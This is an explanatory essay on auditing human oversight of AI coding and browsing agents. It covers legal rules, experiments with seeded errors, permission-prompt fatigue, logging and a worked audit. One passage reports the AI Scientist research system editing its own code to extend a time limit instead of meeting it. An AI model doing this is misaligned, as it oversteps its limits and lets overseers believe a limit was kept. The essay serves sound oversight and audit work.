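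They recommend at least two further layers. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many decisions and may lead to retraining or redesigning the system. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. Someone reviewing a month of Tom's sessions might notice that he never refused anything, which nobody could see from a single prompt.

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards of effectiveness: people can take over when the system fails, they can detect and override its errors, or they and the system achieve better results together than either would alone. A reviewer who approves everything without checking fails the second standard, and this can continue for years if the system seldom breaks down. They also warn that poor design can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

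### Checklists and performance tests

An organisation could try to demonstrate effective oversight with a checklist. Langer and colleagues give example items based on Article 14: the overseer has been told about the tendency to trust AI outputs too much, the overseer has received adequate training, and there is a stop button. Tom's employer could tick all three without changing what he did at the prompt.

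The alternative to a checklist is to test performance. People oversee a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when they should and choose the right decisions to override. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was close to such a test. All the testers could refuse, which would have satisfied a checklist, but most didn't refuse.

Performance tests cost much more and require people who know how to run them. Results from one field, such as hiring, may not transfer to another, such as medicine, and an organisation might have to repeat the tests after an update or a change of staff. Fairness is particularly difficult to test because its definitions conflict, so people may disagree about which outputs are faulty.

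Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, perhaps by running a performance test when a checklist gives unclear results. That order could miss the worst cases, because an overseer who approves everything can still clearly pass a checklist. It would be better to use the checklist to reject arrangements that can't work, such as those without a way to stop the system, and then run performance tests on the remaining ones where mistakes would do serious harm.

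### Logging as a separate duty

Kainan and Hershman stress that Articles 12 and 14 impose different duties, because a company can keep excellent logs of a process that nobody oversees, or have a supervisor who stops bad decisions but leaves no record. Logs can support oversight, especially the kind that looks for patterns, but somebody still has to read them and act.

Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose a format for connecting the logs of agents' sessions to what the agents produced. Existing commit records show what changed in the code but not which sessions led to the change. Under their proposal, software outside the agent's control would log the prompts, the model's reasoning, its replies and its tool calls. When the work was complete, the software would sign a statement linking those logs to the result.

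The statement would record the agent software, an accountable owner, the outcome, and the start and end times. It could also list the models, tools, company policies, task and human reviewers. A digital fingerprint of each log would reveal later changes. Before anyone merged or released the code, another program would check the statement against company rules and could block the work if the statement was missing or named no reviewer.

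This would let auditors of agents trace a faulty change to all the sessions behind it, including those of other agents, and find every result that a compromised tool had affected. But the format records who reviewed the work, not how. In one of the paper's invented examples, a developer is both the owner and the reviewer of a change that took three sessions. The only log printed in full contains her prompt and the agent's actions, but no event in which she examines the result.

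A signature shows which signer produced the statement and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't establish that the statement is true or complete, as Kainan and Hershman acknowledge. They describe a design but don't report results from a working system. Even if the system worked perfectly, a company could end up with a signed, tamper-evident record of someone approving a decision without really reviewing it.

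### When people don't use their authority

The hiring manager in the ICO's case had training, access to the answers and the power to accept a red candidate, but used none of them. The main difficulty for a view based on authority is that a competent person may have the formal power to change an outcome but be very unlikely to use it because of their habits.

Organisations may not notice the difference. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and most employers in the ICO's recruitment work had also believed that their managers were meaningfully involved.

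A defender of the view could reply that the manager never had real authority, because real authority includes enough time, knowledge and attention to use it. This is a good reply, close to what Sterz and colleagues argue, but it makes the view much less simple. An auditor can learn from a job description who had the right to refuse, but has to study what people did to learn whether they knew enough and paid attention.

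The law also depends partly on where a decision originates. In *SCHUFA*, the court had to consider how strongly lenders relied on a score someone else had produced. Under the UK's test, one must also consider how far profiling led to a decision. In both cases, what happened before the human became involved affects whether the human's part counts.

The rules differ in how closely they reach what reviewers do.

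| Rule | What it requires of human conduct | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators interpret it | Reviewers must weigh up the system's recommendation | Yes |
| UK rules on solely automated decisions | A person must be meaningfully involved in each decision, or the organisation must provide safeguards | Yes |
| UK rules for the intelligence services | A person must have an opportunity to affect the decision, but needn't use it | Yes |
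| AI Act Article 12 | Nothing directly, since it concerns the system's ability to keep logs | No |
| AI Act Article 14 | Mostly nothing directly, since it concerns whether people can oversee the system | No |
| AI Act Article 26 | Deployers must assign capable people, monitor the system and keep logs | No |

As an exception, Article 14 imposes a duty to check when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities may be exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

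Baum and Laux think Article 14 may protect people better than Article 22, because a perfunctory click could satisfy Article 22's wording. They are right about the wording, but the regulators' guidance already rejects perfunctory clicks. Article 14's weakness is that people may be able to oversee a system and still not do it. How well it protects people will depend largely on whether regulators accept training certificates and stop buttons as evidence of effective oversight, or ask organisations to show that their overseers catch mistakes.

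Few of these rules would apply to Tom or Farid. Article 22 and its UK successor cover decisions that significantly affect individuals, and cancelling an evening class may not count as one. The AI Act's duties cover high-risk systems, and Kainan and Hershman point out that they don't automatically extend to a tool used to develop another product. The shop and the college would mostly have to decide for themselves what an approval must involve, and then check whether their staff were doing it.

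## Whether visible checking shows that the work was examined

To find out whether its staff examined what they approved, Tom's shop would probably start with its existing logs and trust the sessions with plenty of questions, tests and edits. This works only if visible checking goes together with real examination. The turn-by-turn view depends on that link, because its evidence is what people show each other. People who trust only experiments doubt the link, and would rather see what a reviewer does when the agent is wrong. Several experiments published in 2026 bear on the dispute, because the researchers recorded how people checked an AI system's work and knew where the mistakes were.

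### Claiming to understand and showing it

Conversation analysts distinguish between responses that claim understanding and responses that demonstrate it. Mondada (2011), in *Understanding as an embodied, situated and sequential achievement in interaction*, discusses an invented example from Sacks's lectures. Someone asks where a visitor is staying, and the visitor answers "Pacific Palisades". A reply of "oh, Pacific Palisades" only claims understanding, since anybody could repeat the name. A reply of "oh, at the west side of town" demonstrates it, because the speaker has to know where the place is. A mistaken reply such as "oh, in the center of town" would also expose a misunderstanding that the visitor could correct.

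By this standard, "Yes, go ahead" and "looks good" are claims, while Farid's remark that two students need the sign-language class for work is a demonstration. So the turn-by-turn view predicts that people catch more mistakes in sessions where their turns could only have come from someone who understood the work, without having to predict that busy sessions are careful ones.

Even this prediction may not hold when one party is an agent. Mondada points out that people rarely demonstrate their understanding openly. They mostly show it by carrying on, and they can rely on this because they watch each other closely. In a French car showroom, Mondada filmed a salesman explaining the dashboard controls to a buyer. When she didn't respond to one explanation, he added to it until she nodded. Moerman and Sacks, whom Mondada quotes, wrote that people in conversation establish understanding as they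 go, without "surprise quizzes". An agent that proceeds at the first "yes" doesn't watch the reviewer in this way, which is a good reason to quiz the reviewer. Researchers do this with seeded errors, known faults that they place in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them.

### Code that passed its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code that visibly failed for another, and code with a silent defect for the remaining one. The order varied between participants. A silent defect broke one of the task's requirements but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before submitting their work. The researchers had told everyone that these checks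 covered only basic functions.

Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. The researchers recorded all of this, as well as keystrokes, eye movements and heart rate. There were 71 silent-defect tasks instead of the planned 72 because one participant did no recorded work on their last one.

In one task, the agent wrote code to calculate what each member of a club owed, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the error. A participant who entered an approved charge and an equal refund, however, would see a balance other than zero.

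Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. In 40 of these, they investigated a risk connected with the task's requirements. In another 23, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning an old example or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. Of the 40 relevant attempts, 35 produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In the other five, participants investigated plausible problems that the code didn't have. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 tasks with revealing evidence and misread the evidence in the rest. They fixed 26 of the 30 defects they recognised and two more by other routes, at least one of them by reading and editing the code directly. In total, they fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks (39%).

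The counts allow a comparison that matters to anyone reading a log.

| What a reader looks for | Defects fixed where it was present | Defects fixed where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Any checking beyond the compulsory checks | 28 of 65 (43%) | 0 of 6 |
| Checking relevant to the task's requirements | 26 of 40 (65%) | 2 of 31 (6%) |
| Evidence that could have revealed the defect | 26 of 35 (74%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |

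The presence of checking hardly distinguishes successful tasks from failed ones, because nearly everyone did some. An auditor who passed every session with extra checking would have passed 37 of the 43 tasks in which the defect survived. Relevant checking distinguishes them much better, which is roughly what one would expect from Sacks's distinction. "Please check the code" would fit any task, just as anyone can repeat the name of a place, but checking a refund equal to the charge makes sense only to someone who has thought about how refunds should work.

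Participants did relevant checking but still left 14 defects in place. Reading each turn together with the one after it should help with some of these. If a participant ran a test that revealed a defect but misread the result, a full log would contain the test, the wrong output and no correction. A reader who stopped at the test would wrongly credit the participant with catching the defect.

The second round gives further evidence against counting checks, because participants fixed more defects while checking about as often. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but the share of tasks with extra checking was 92% in the first round and 91% in the second. The share of tasks with relevant checking rose from 50% to 63%, although this increase could be chance after accounting for differences between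 the tasks. The improvement in recognising and fixing defects was clearer.

### What the coders knew

An auditor probably couldn't separate good sessions from bad ones as well as Dissanayake and colleagues did. Their coders knew each task's requirements and exactly what was wrong with the code. An auditor who knew only the requirements could tell that a test of refunds addresses something the task asked for and that "check it again" doesn't. But only someone who knows the fault can tell that the equal refund would have exposed it and the cancelled charge would not. In ordinary work, an auditor may not even know whether there is a fault.

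Knowing the answer may also have made the coders more willing to call a test relevant when it came close to the defect. When the meaning of a message or action was unclear, they watched video from the participant's glasses, which ordinary logs don't include.

The coding was reasonably consistent for judgements of this kind. One researcher coded everything, and another independently coded 24% of it. They agreed on 75% of those items, with a kappa of 0.63 on a version that gives partial credit for near misses. But the coders had the answers, so the gap between 65% and 6% is best read as what people might achieve by reading logs under very good conditions.

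### Time, pauses and confidence

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they found the problem, compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went to repairing the fault and testing the repair, so the difference may overstate how well an auditor could use time spent to judge whether someone examined the work.

Review time also reveals little about how well the work was examined when the tasks differ. Participants fixed nine of 12 defects in the refund task, in about six minutes on average. In another task, the agent's code was supposed to merge overlapping class times, but it also merged classes that ran back to back. Participants spent almost nine minutes on that task on average, and only one of 12 fixed the defect. A rule that flagged every review under seven minutes would have flagged the average refund review but not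 the average review of class times.

According to the keyboard records, participants spent 62% of the time without typing in tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% where they missed it. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movement did not distinguish the two. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that participants were reading the code, returning to the requirements or thinking about unusual cases during the pauses. That seems likely, though they may have spent some of the pauses waiting for the agent. People are also less likely to take a break in a laboratory, as Tom may have done at work.

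Eye tracking didn't resolve the ambiguity. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people who fixed the defect moved their eyes between points less often. But 16 participants fixed one defect and missed another, and when each was compared only with themselves, most of the differences disappeared and one reversed. Heart rate and breathing didn't reliably distinguish success from failure either. If eye tracking can't show whether someone is examining the code, the gap between two timestamps probably can't either.

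Other studies found weaker links between time spent checking and catching mistakes. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested one line of code at a time and occasionally suggested a wrong one, such as a line that subtracted from a counter when the student needed to add. Students who looked at suggestions for longer accepted somewhat fewer of the wrong ones (a correlation of −0.26). Those who ran their code more often, which teachers usually regard as a good habit, tended to accept more of them. The strongest correlation, 0.73, was between accepting suggestions with a single keystroke and accepting wrong ones, partly because students who accept more suggestions overall will also accept more wrong ones. Hutchison and colleagues also point out that a quick response can come from an expert who recognises a bad suggestion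 at once or from somebody in a hurry.

Asking people how sure they are doesn't help much. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed, and only one said the opposite. A manager could therefore learn something when someone says they checked a piece of work less carefully than usual.

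### Careful checks of the wrong thing

A check can also be specific and competent but aimed at the wrong part of the work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who reviewed an agent that used a web browser. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

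In the third study, participants often checked the parts where a right answer was easy to recognise, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. In the aquarium example, this would mean correctly recalculating the savings from a price that the agent had made up. In a log, the recalculation would look like close engagement. The time participants took again differed little between catching an error and missing one. With the standard display, they took 271 seconds on average when they caught an error and 252 when they missed one. With a new display, they took 230 and 234. A soft limit of five minutes probably reduced these differences.

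The reasons people gave could be misleading too. In the second study, those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable; one wrote that the steps "seem logical". This complicates the earlier advice to look for accounts that depend on the details of a proposal, since a person can describe the agent's steps accurately without knowing whether it carried them out properly. An auditor would do better to ask whether the person could have given the same reason if the answer had been wrong. For example, a person could usually still say "It went to the official website" about a wrong answer, but not "The price on the page matches the one it used".

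An auditor who relies on the agent's description can repeat the reviewer's mistake. One participant in the first study read that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, but the basket contained two.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares the number of checks with the kind of checks. An assertion is a line of code stating what must be true of a program's result. In the main experiment, 86 programmers judged whether assertions written by language models were right. They recognised 74% of the correct ones but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. They spent an average of 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one.

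Ten more programmers then thought aloud while making five judgements each. Some compared the assertion with the requirements part by part, some traced its logic, and some tried examples that ought to pass or fail. They often combined methods, but the number they used had no clear relation to whether they were right. Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 judgements, including seven of the 11 that were wrong. The sample is small, and a log would not normally contain people's thoughts, but here an auditor would have learned more from which methods the programmers used than from how many.

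### A planted command

Permission prompts give people much less room to show what they have understood. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. People may examine plans more carefully, or plans may just give them more to disagree with.

The 97% covers only the prompts people still see. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working.

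The company's experiment is more informative because one prompt per session showed a dangerous command that all 1,053 paid testers should have refused. Only 143 (13.6%) did, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The artificial setting could have pushed the result in either direction. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful even though they didn't know what the evaluation was about. Their technical background also matters, since judging a shell command requires being able to read it. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", while the caption of its chart, as Willison (2026) reproduces it, calls them "paid developers".

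Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the figures to justify a new default that asks people for approval less often, and poor human performance supports that argument. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but wants more independent evidence for the company's security claims. The broad finding that many people approve commands they haven't examined fits the other evidence well, but the exact percentage may not apply to developers working on systems they care about.

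The fall from 17% to 5% should also be read with some caution. Unless the timing of the dangerous command was randomized for each tester, some of the difference may come from who reached 50 prompts, since people who don't read get through prompts faster. If the fall is mainly due to fatigue, though, the sixtieth "accept" in a session is weaker evidence that anybody read the command than the third, even though they look identical in the log. Conversation analysts would agree that a turn's meaning depends on its place, but they normally study neighboring turns, whereas someone reading a log would need to look back over the whole session.

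*Looks Fine to Me* contains weak evidence of a similar effect over a shorter stretch. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. A single success may be enough to make people relax, though only six people contributed to those 11 tasks.

### Care in one part of the work

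*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives auditors a reason not to trust a person's bare approvals more when there is excellent evidence of examination elsewhere in the session, such as a test that fits the requirements exactly. The researchers surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked both how carefully they reviewed the agent's code and how often they approved its actions without looking closely.

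Among the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was small enough to be chance. The actions included running destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets, which can do damage that never appears in the finished code. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This may be partly because they used agents more, although the difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for that.

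Developers who inspected diffs were an exception. They less often approved four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands, without close review. These habits are self-reported, and careful reviewers may be more willing to admit to lapses. Still, an auditor who finds a careful code review should probably credit the person only with that review. Farid's question about postal enrolments is good evidence that he examined the numbers, but it doesn't show that he read the email to the students.

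### When there is nothing to find

The result that most favours log reading is limited because every silent-defect task contained a mistake. A participant who found it had to change the code or get the agent to change it, so success always left a trace. In ordinary work, most proposals may be sound, and a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong approves them without changing the code. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also completed 72 tasks with correct code, but those tasks don't show which participants would have caught a defect.

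So the figure of two in 31 doesn't apply to correct work. When a log contains no relevant checking, the reviewer may have skipped the work, read it silently, or checked it in another window, as Anneke did. Visible checks that fit the work deserve some credit. Their absence is a reason to look further, but doesn't by itself show that someone ratified the proposal.

A study could close much of this gap by testing whether logs of how people review sound work predict how many errors they catch elsewhere. Reviewers would go through a long series of an agent's proposals, most of them sound, with errors planted in a few picked at random. Coders who knew the requirements, but not the errors or who had caught them, would read only each reviewer's logs for the sound proposals and predict how many planted errors that reviewer caught. If the predictions were accurate, visible checking would be a sign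 of examination even when there was nothing to find.

The coders' judgments would also have to outperform simpler predictors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, so an auditor could predict fairly well who would fix defects by asking how long each person had been programming. To test for silent examination, the researchers could offer a randomly chosen half of the reviewers a large bonus for every error they caught. If the bonus made people catch many more errors but the coders couldn't tell from the logs who had been offered it, the extra examination must have been invisible to them. This would apply the logic of counterfactual influence to attention, by changing how hard people look and measuring the effect.

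The study would need to be larger than the existing ones. A difference as wide as 65% against 6% would show up in a few dozen tasks. But if coders who didn't know the answers sorted the reviews into two groups, and one caught 50% of errors while the other caught 30%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 90 seeded errors in each group, even if every error came from a different reviewer. Because each reviewer would contribute several, the study would need more. It should also use people's own projects, since neither the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* nor Anthropic's testers had to deal with the consequences of the code they accepted.

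## How to audit for rubber-stamp oversight

Rubber-stamp oversight is human review that takes place but would seldom change a wrong outcome. Approval rates alone are not enough to detect it, because excellent reviewers and useless ones can approve the same share of requests. An organisation that suspects rubber-stamping will probably still look at approval rates first, since its software already counts approvals.

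### Why an approval rate can't settle the matter

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 1% of which deserve refusal, and the reviewers approve 97%. They refuse 300 requests in all. Let b be the share of requests that are bad, c the share of bad requests that the reviewers refuse, and f the share of good requests that they refuse. Then

refusal rate = bc + (1 − b)f.

The refusal rate is 0.03 and b is 0.01, but many pairs of c and f fit those figures. Here are two of them.

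| | Reviewer who catches everything | Reviewer who catches little |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests refused | 100 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Good requests refused | 200 of 9,900 (2.0%) | 286 of 9,900 (2.9%) |
| All requests refused | 300 | 300 |
| Bad requests approved | 0 | 86 |

The formula gives 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0202 = 0.03 for the first reviewer and 0.01 × 0.14 + 0.99 × 0.0289 = 0.03 for the second. The second reviewer is plausible, since about 14% of Anthropic's paid testers refused the command the company planted.

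An auditor learns more from reading the refused requests than from counting them. A third of the first reviewer's refusals were justified, compared with about one in 21 of the second's, so even 30 refusals would probably be enough to tell the two apart. This check can be misleading when a reviewer refuses only the most blatantly bad commands, since that reviewer will be right nearly every time and still miss most of the bad ones.

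The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) treats the rejection rate as a starting point for further investigation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) takes the stricter view that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That is fair only after enough requests. If 1% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer who sees 50 of them has a 61% chance of finding nothing to refuse. After 300 requests the chance is about 5%, so a record with no refusals starts to look suspicious.

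### Choosing the decisions and sampling them

Most approvals aren't worth an auditor's time. Anthropic used two scales to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. One measured how much harm an action did, from overwriting a scratch file (0) through deleting rows from a live database (7) to company-wide, irreversible damage (10). The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. An auditor could use both scales to find severe actions that nobody clearly requested, and review those first. Tom's deletion would be near the top of the list, since he had asked only for a faster table.

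The organisation should also write down in advance what result would count as failure. Langer and colleagues warn that in hindsight people can defend any form of oversight as the best possible.

The auditor then draws a random sample of the chosen decisions and collects the whole sequence of events for each, including the first instruction, any standing rules, the documents the agent read and whatever happened after the approval. A sample of single approvals would miss Ruth's month-old rule. It would also encourage the auditor to generalise from one careful approval, even though the careful code reviewers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often approved other kinds of action with little scrutiny.

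The audit sample should include plenty of approvals. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's guidance on auditing AI, calls for organisations to log every override and the reason for it. Reviewers who rubber-stamp decisions rarely override them, so this log would be almost empty where the problem was worst. The same page calls for a record of what reviewers considered before their final decisions, which is more useful for this audit.

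### Tracing an outcome back

For each sequence, the auditor looks for the earliest turn after which the outcome would have been the same unless somebody stepped in. It helps to split the outcome into parts first. In Farid's original session, the choice of which five classes to cancel goes back to turn 3, where the agent listed those with fewer than six students. The choice to cancel rather than merge them goes back to turn 6. If his colleagues had written the minimum of six at the top of the enrolment list, the choice of classes would go back to their note.

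The software behind *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* also traces decisions back, then searches forward for reversals, since a person may approve something and undo it ten minutes later. A human checker confirmed every link, including who was credited with each step, in 62 to 86% of the reconstructed chains, depending on the experiment and the kind of chain. That is accurate enough for finding patterns, but a person should reread any chain that could affect somebody's reputation.

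An auditor should trace the agent's actions rather than rely on its summary of them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the distance between what somebody asks of an agent and what it does. One example is the AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A report that such an experiment had "finished within the limit" could be true, but an auditor would have to see the edit to know that the limit had been extended.

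### A coding sheet

Next, the auditor codes what the person added or tested. Each of the following signs could mislead the auditor because it has at least one other explanation.

| Sign in the sequence | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The person adds a condition or change, and the agent carries it out | The person shaped that part of the decision | They passed on a colleague's wish, or the change was trivial |
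| The person gives a reason that depends on details of the case | They examined those details | The agent's message supplied the reason |
| The person runs a test that would have failed if the work were wrong | They examined what the test covers | The agent chose the test, and the person never read the result |
| The person asks for an alternative | They didn't take the options as given | They were putting off the decision |
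| The person asks about a fact the plan depends on | They wanted to know whether the plan was sound | They would have believed any answer |
| The person refuses a request | They judged it and found it wanting | They couldn't understand it, or clicked the wrong button |
| The person approves faster than anyone could read | They ratified the proposal | They knew the plan already, as Ruth did |
| The person approves a long run of requests without visible checks | They ratified them | The requests were sound, and they checked in another window |

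Two people should code part of the sample separately, since even careful coders often disagree about what a message is for. They should record each sign individually, not add them up into a score.

An auditor can see some signs only by comparing many decisions by the same person. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for review times that shrink while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't grow when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also suggest checking whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise, reasoning that a reviewer who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. That suspicion is reasonable, though an experienced reviewer may have stopped asking because they know the answers.

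### Interviews with the log open

For many approvals, the coding will show no sign of either review or rubber-stamping, so the auditor should interview some of the people who gave them. General questions are of little use because the answers show only what people believe about their own habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, for example, 47.7% of the practitioners surveyed believed that they read permission requests carefully.

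A better method is to open the log at the approval prompt, hide everything that came later, and check what Tom had seen and opened by then. The auditor can also ask him to point to the part of the command that selected which customers to delete. If he can't find it, he probably didn't understand the command when he approved it. If he can, he may have worked it out since, so a correct answer is weaker evidence than a wrong one.

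Interviews can also reveal that a reviewer had no practical way to refuse. In an example from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, monitoring software alerts a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has told the manager how to change anything in the system. An auditor who read only the log might conclude that the manager had accepted the alert.

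### Planting errors

The last step is a small test with seeded errors, and choosing the errors takes most of the work. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. Human reviewers may do better or worse, but the test should include missing steps. For Tom's shop, one seeded error could be a deletion plan without a check for open refunds.

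Litvak doesn't know how well the planted errors match those in real papers. An organisation can make its own planted errors more realistic by copying mistakes its agent has already made. It also needs to count how often reviewers refuse sound requests, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every planted error. Litvak didn't measure this for the AI systems.

Before using an error to judge a reviewer, the auditor should confirm that a competent person could have found it with the information available at the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports and attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. If a reviewer misses an error of this kind, the auditor can't conclude that the reviewer was rubber-stamping,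 because the prompt didn't show enough to find it.

The conditions in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggest also measuring how many seeded faults the same people find without the machine. People who find most of them unaided but few in daily work probably lack time or attention, while those who find few in either case need training or a different job.

### A worked audit

In an invented audit, a mail-order company has 25 employees who approve an agent's changes to customer accounts. They approve 97% of its requests. Over two months, an auditor plants 50 errors in the permission prompts, two for each employee. One such error is a refund to the wrong account. The managers agreed beforehand to replace the approval step if it caught fewer than half of the planted errors. The employees refuse seven of the 50.

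The catch rate is 7/50, or 14%. With so few errors, luck could easily have moved the result, so the auditor calculates a 95% interval by Wilson's method:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.14, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the interval is (0.178 ± 0.104)/1.077, or about 7 to 26%. The true uncertainty may be somewhat larger because each employee received two errors, and a few attentive people could account for most of the catches. Still, the interval is far below one half.

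The employees' seven refusals show that they noticed some of the seeded errors. At their usual refusal rate of about 3%, they would have refused only one or two, and seven or more would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

The auditor also codes 60 sequences that ended in an important change to an account.

| Result of the coding | Sequences |
|---|---|
| The approver added a condition or change, and the agent carried it out | 14 |
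| The approver ran a relevant test or gave a detailed reason, but changed nothing | 10 |
| No sign from the approver, but a manager's rule or instruction had fixed the outcome | 9 |
| No sign from the approver, and the agent had fixed the outcome | 27 |

The auditor then interviews the approvers in 12 of the last 27 sequences. In three of the 12 (25%), browser records confirm that the approver opened the customer's order just before approving. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 53%.

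The auditor can conclude that the approval step is a weak safeguard, because it would probably let through at least three quarters of errors like the seeded ones. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are bad in similar ways, between 74 and 93 of them would reach customers. This doesn't show that the agent runs the company's accounts, because in 23 of the 60 sequences people had shaped the outcome through changes, rules or instructions, mostly before the final prompt. The test didn't measure how well those people examine plans, since all the seeded errors were in permission prompts.

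The auditor can conclude less about a single decision. In the 14 sequences with a condition, the auditor can say that the approver shaped the part that the condition affected. In the 27 without a sign, the auditor can say only that the log contains no evidence of examination, and three of the 12 interviews turned up such evidence elsewhere. The 14% covers only bad requests, and a person can examine one and still miss the fault, so it isn't the chance that somebody examined a particular request.

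The test is also weak evidence about any one employee. Someone who normally catches 70% of errors would miss both of their test errors 9% of the time, so in a team of 25 such people, two or three would appear to catch nothing. The results belong in a report on the process, without employees' names.

### Reasons written for show

The audit will be harder to repeat because reviewers will learn what auditors look for. If they hear that auditors credit detailed reasons, they can write them. Mitchell and colleagues mention this risk as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people aim for it.

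Making the form longer probably won't help. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested requiring AI reviewers to also copy out the total cost of the alternative they recommended. Over 288 cases, one model's exactly right answers fell from 23 to 17. Another's rose from 24 to 34, but its rate of complying with the task's constraints fell from 99% to 94%. People may respond differently, but they may also just type "checked, all fine" in a compulsory comment box and carry on.

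Agents make this worse because they can draft a reason in a second and fill it with details of the case. Such details earn credit on the coding sheet, but they are weak evidence that the person reviewed the case if the approval screen suggests a reason. The auditor should find out who wrote the first version and what the person changed. An organisation that wants to use reasons as evidence should remove the suggestions from the screen.

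Mitchell and colleagues and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* both recommend that people record their own judgement before they see the agent's. This limits anchoring, which can do harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it made the racial disparity in those decisions wider.

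Auditors can also compare the judgements reviewers record before seeing the agent's proposal with their final decisions. If reviewers' first judgements differ from the agent's in 20% of cases but their final decisions differ in only 1%, the agent's proposals are probably changing many minds, whether for good reasons or bad. The method suits decisions such as refunds and job applications, but it is unworkable for someone reviewing two hundred shell commands a day.

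Seeded errors are harder to fake, because no amount of well-written explanation turns a missed error into a caught one.

### Privacy, live tests and blame

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for monitoring reviewers are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the data to judge performance. Monitoring can also discourage reviewers from correcting an algorithm, which is the behaviour it is supposed to protect. The Dutch authority cites a study of Polish employment offices, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made to an algorithm's results, and staff seldom changed anything for fear of punishment.

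An organisation can limit the harm by telling staff that it will run tests, though not when, and by collecting only the logs the audit needs. It could also give managers only team results and delete the individual records afterwards. This loses some information about who needs help, but people who expect punishment will hide their doubts, and auditors will then find less.

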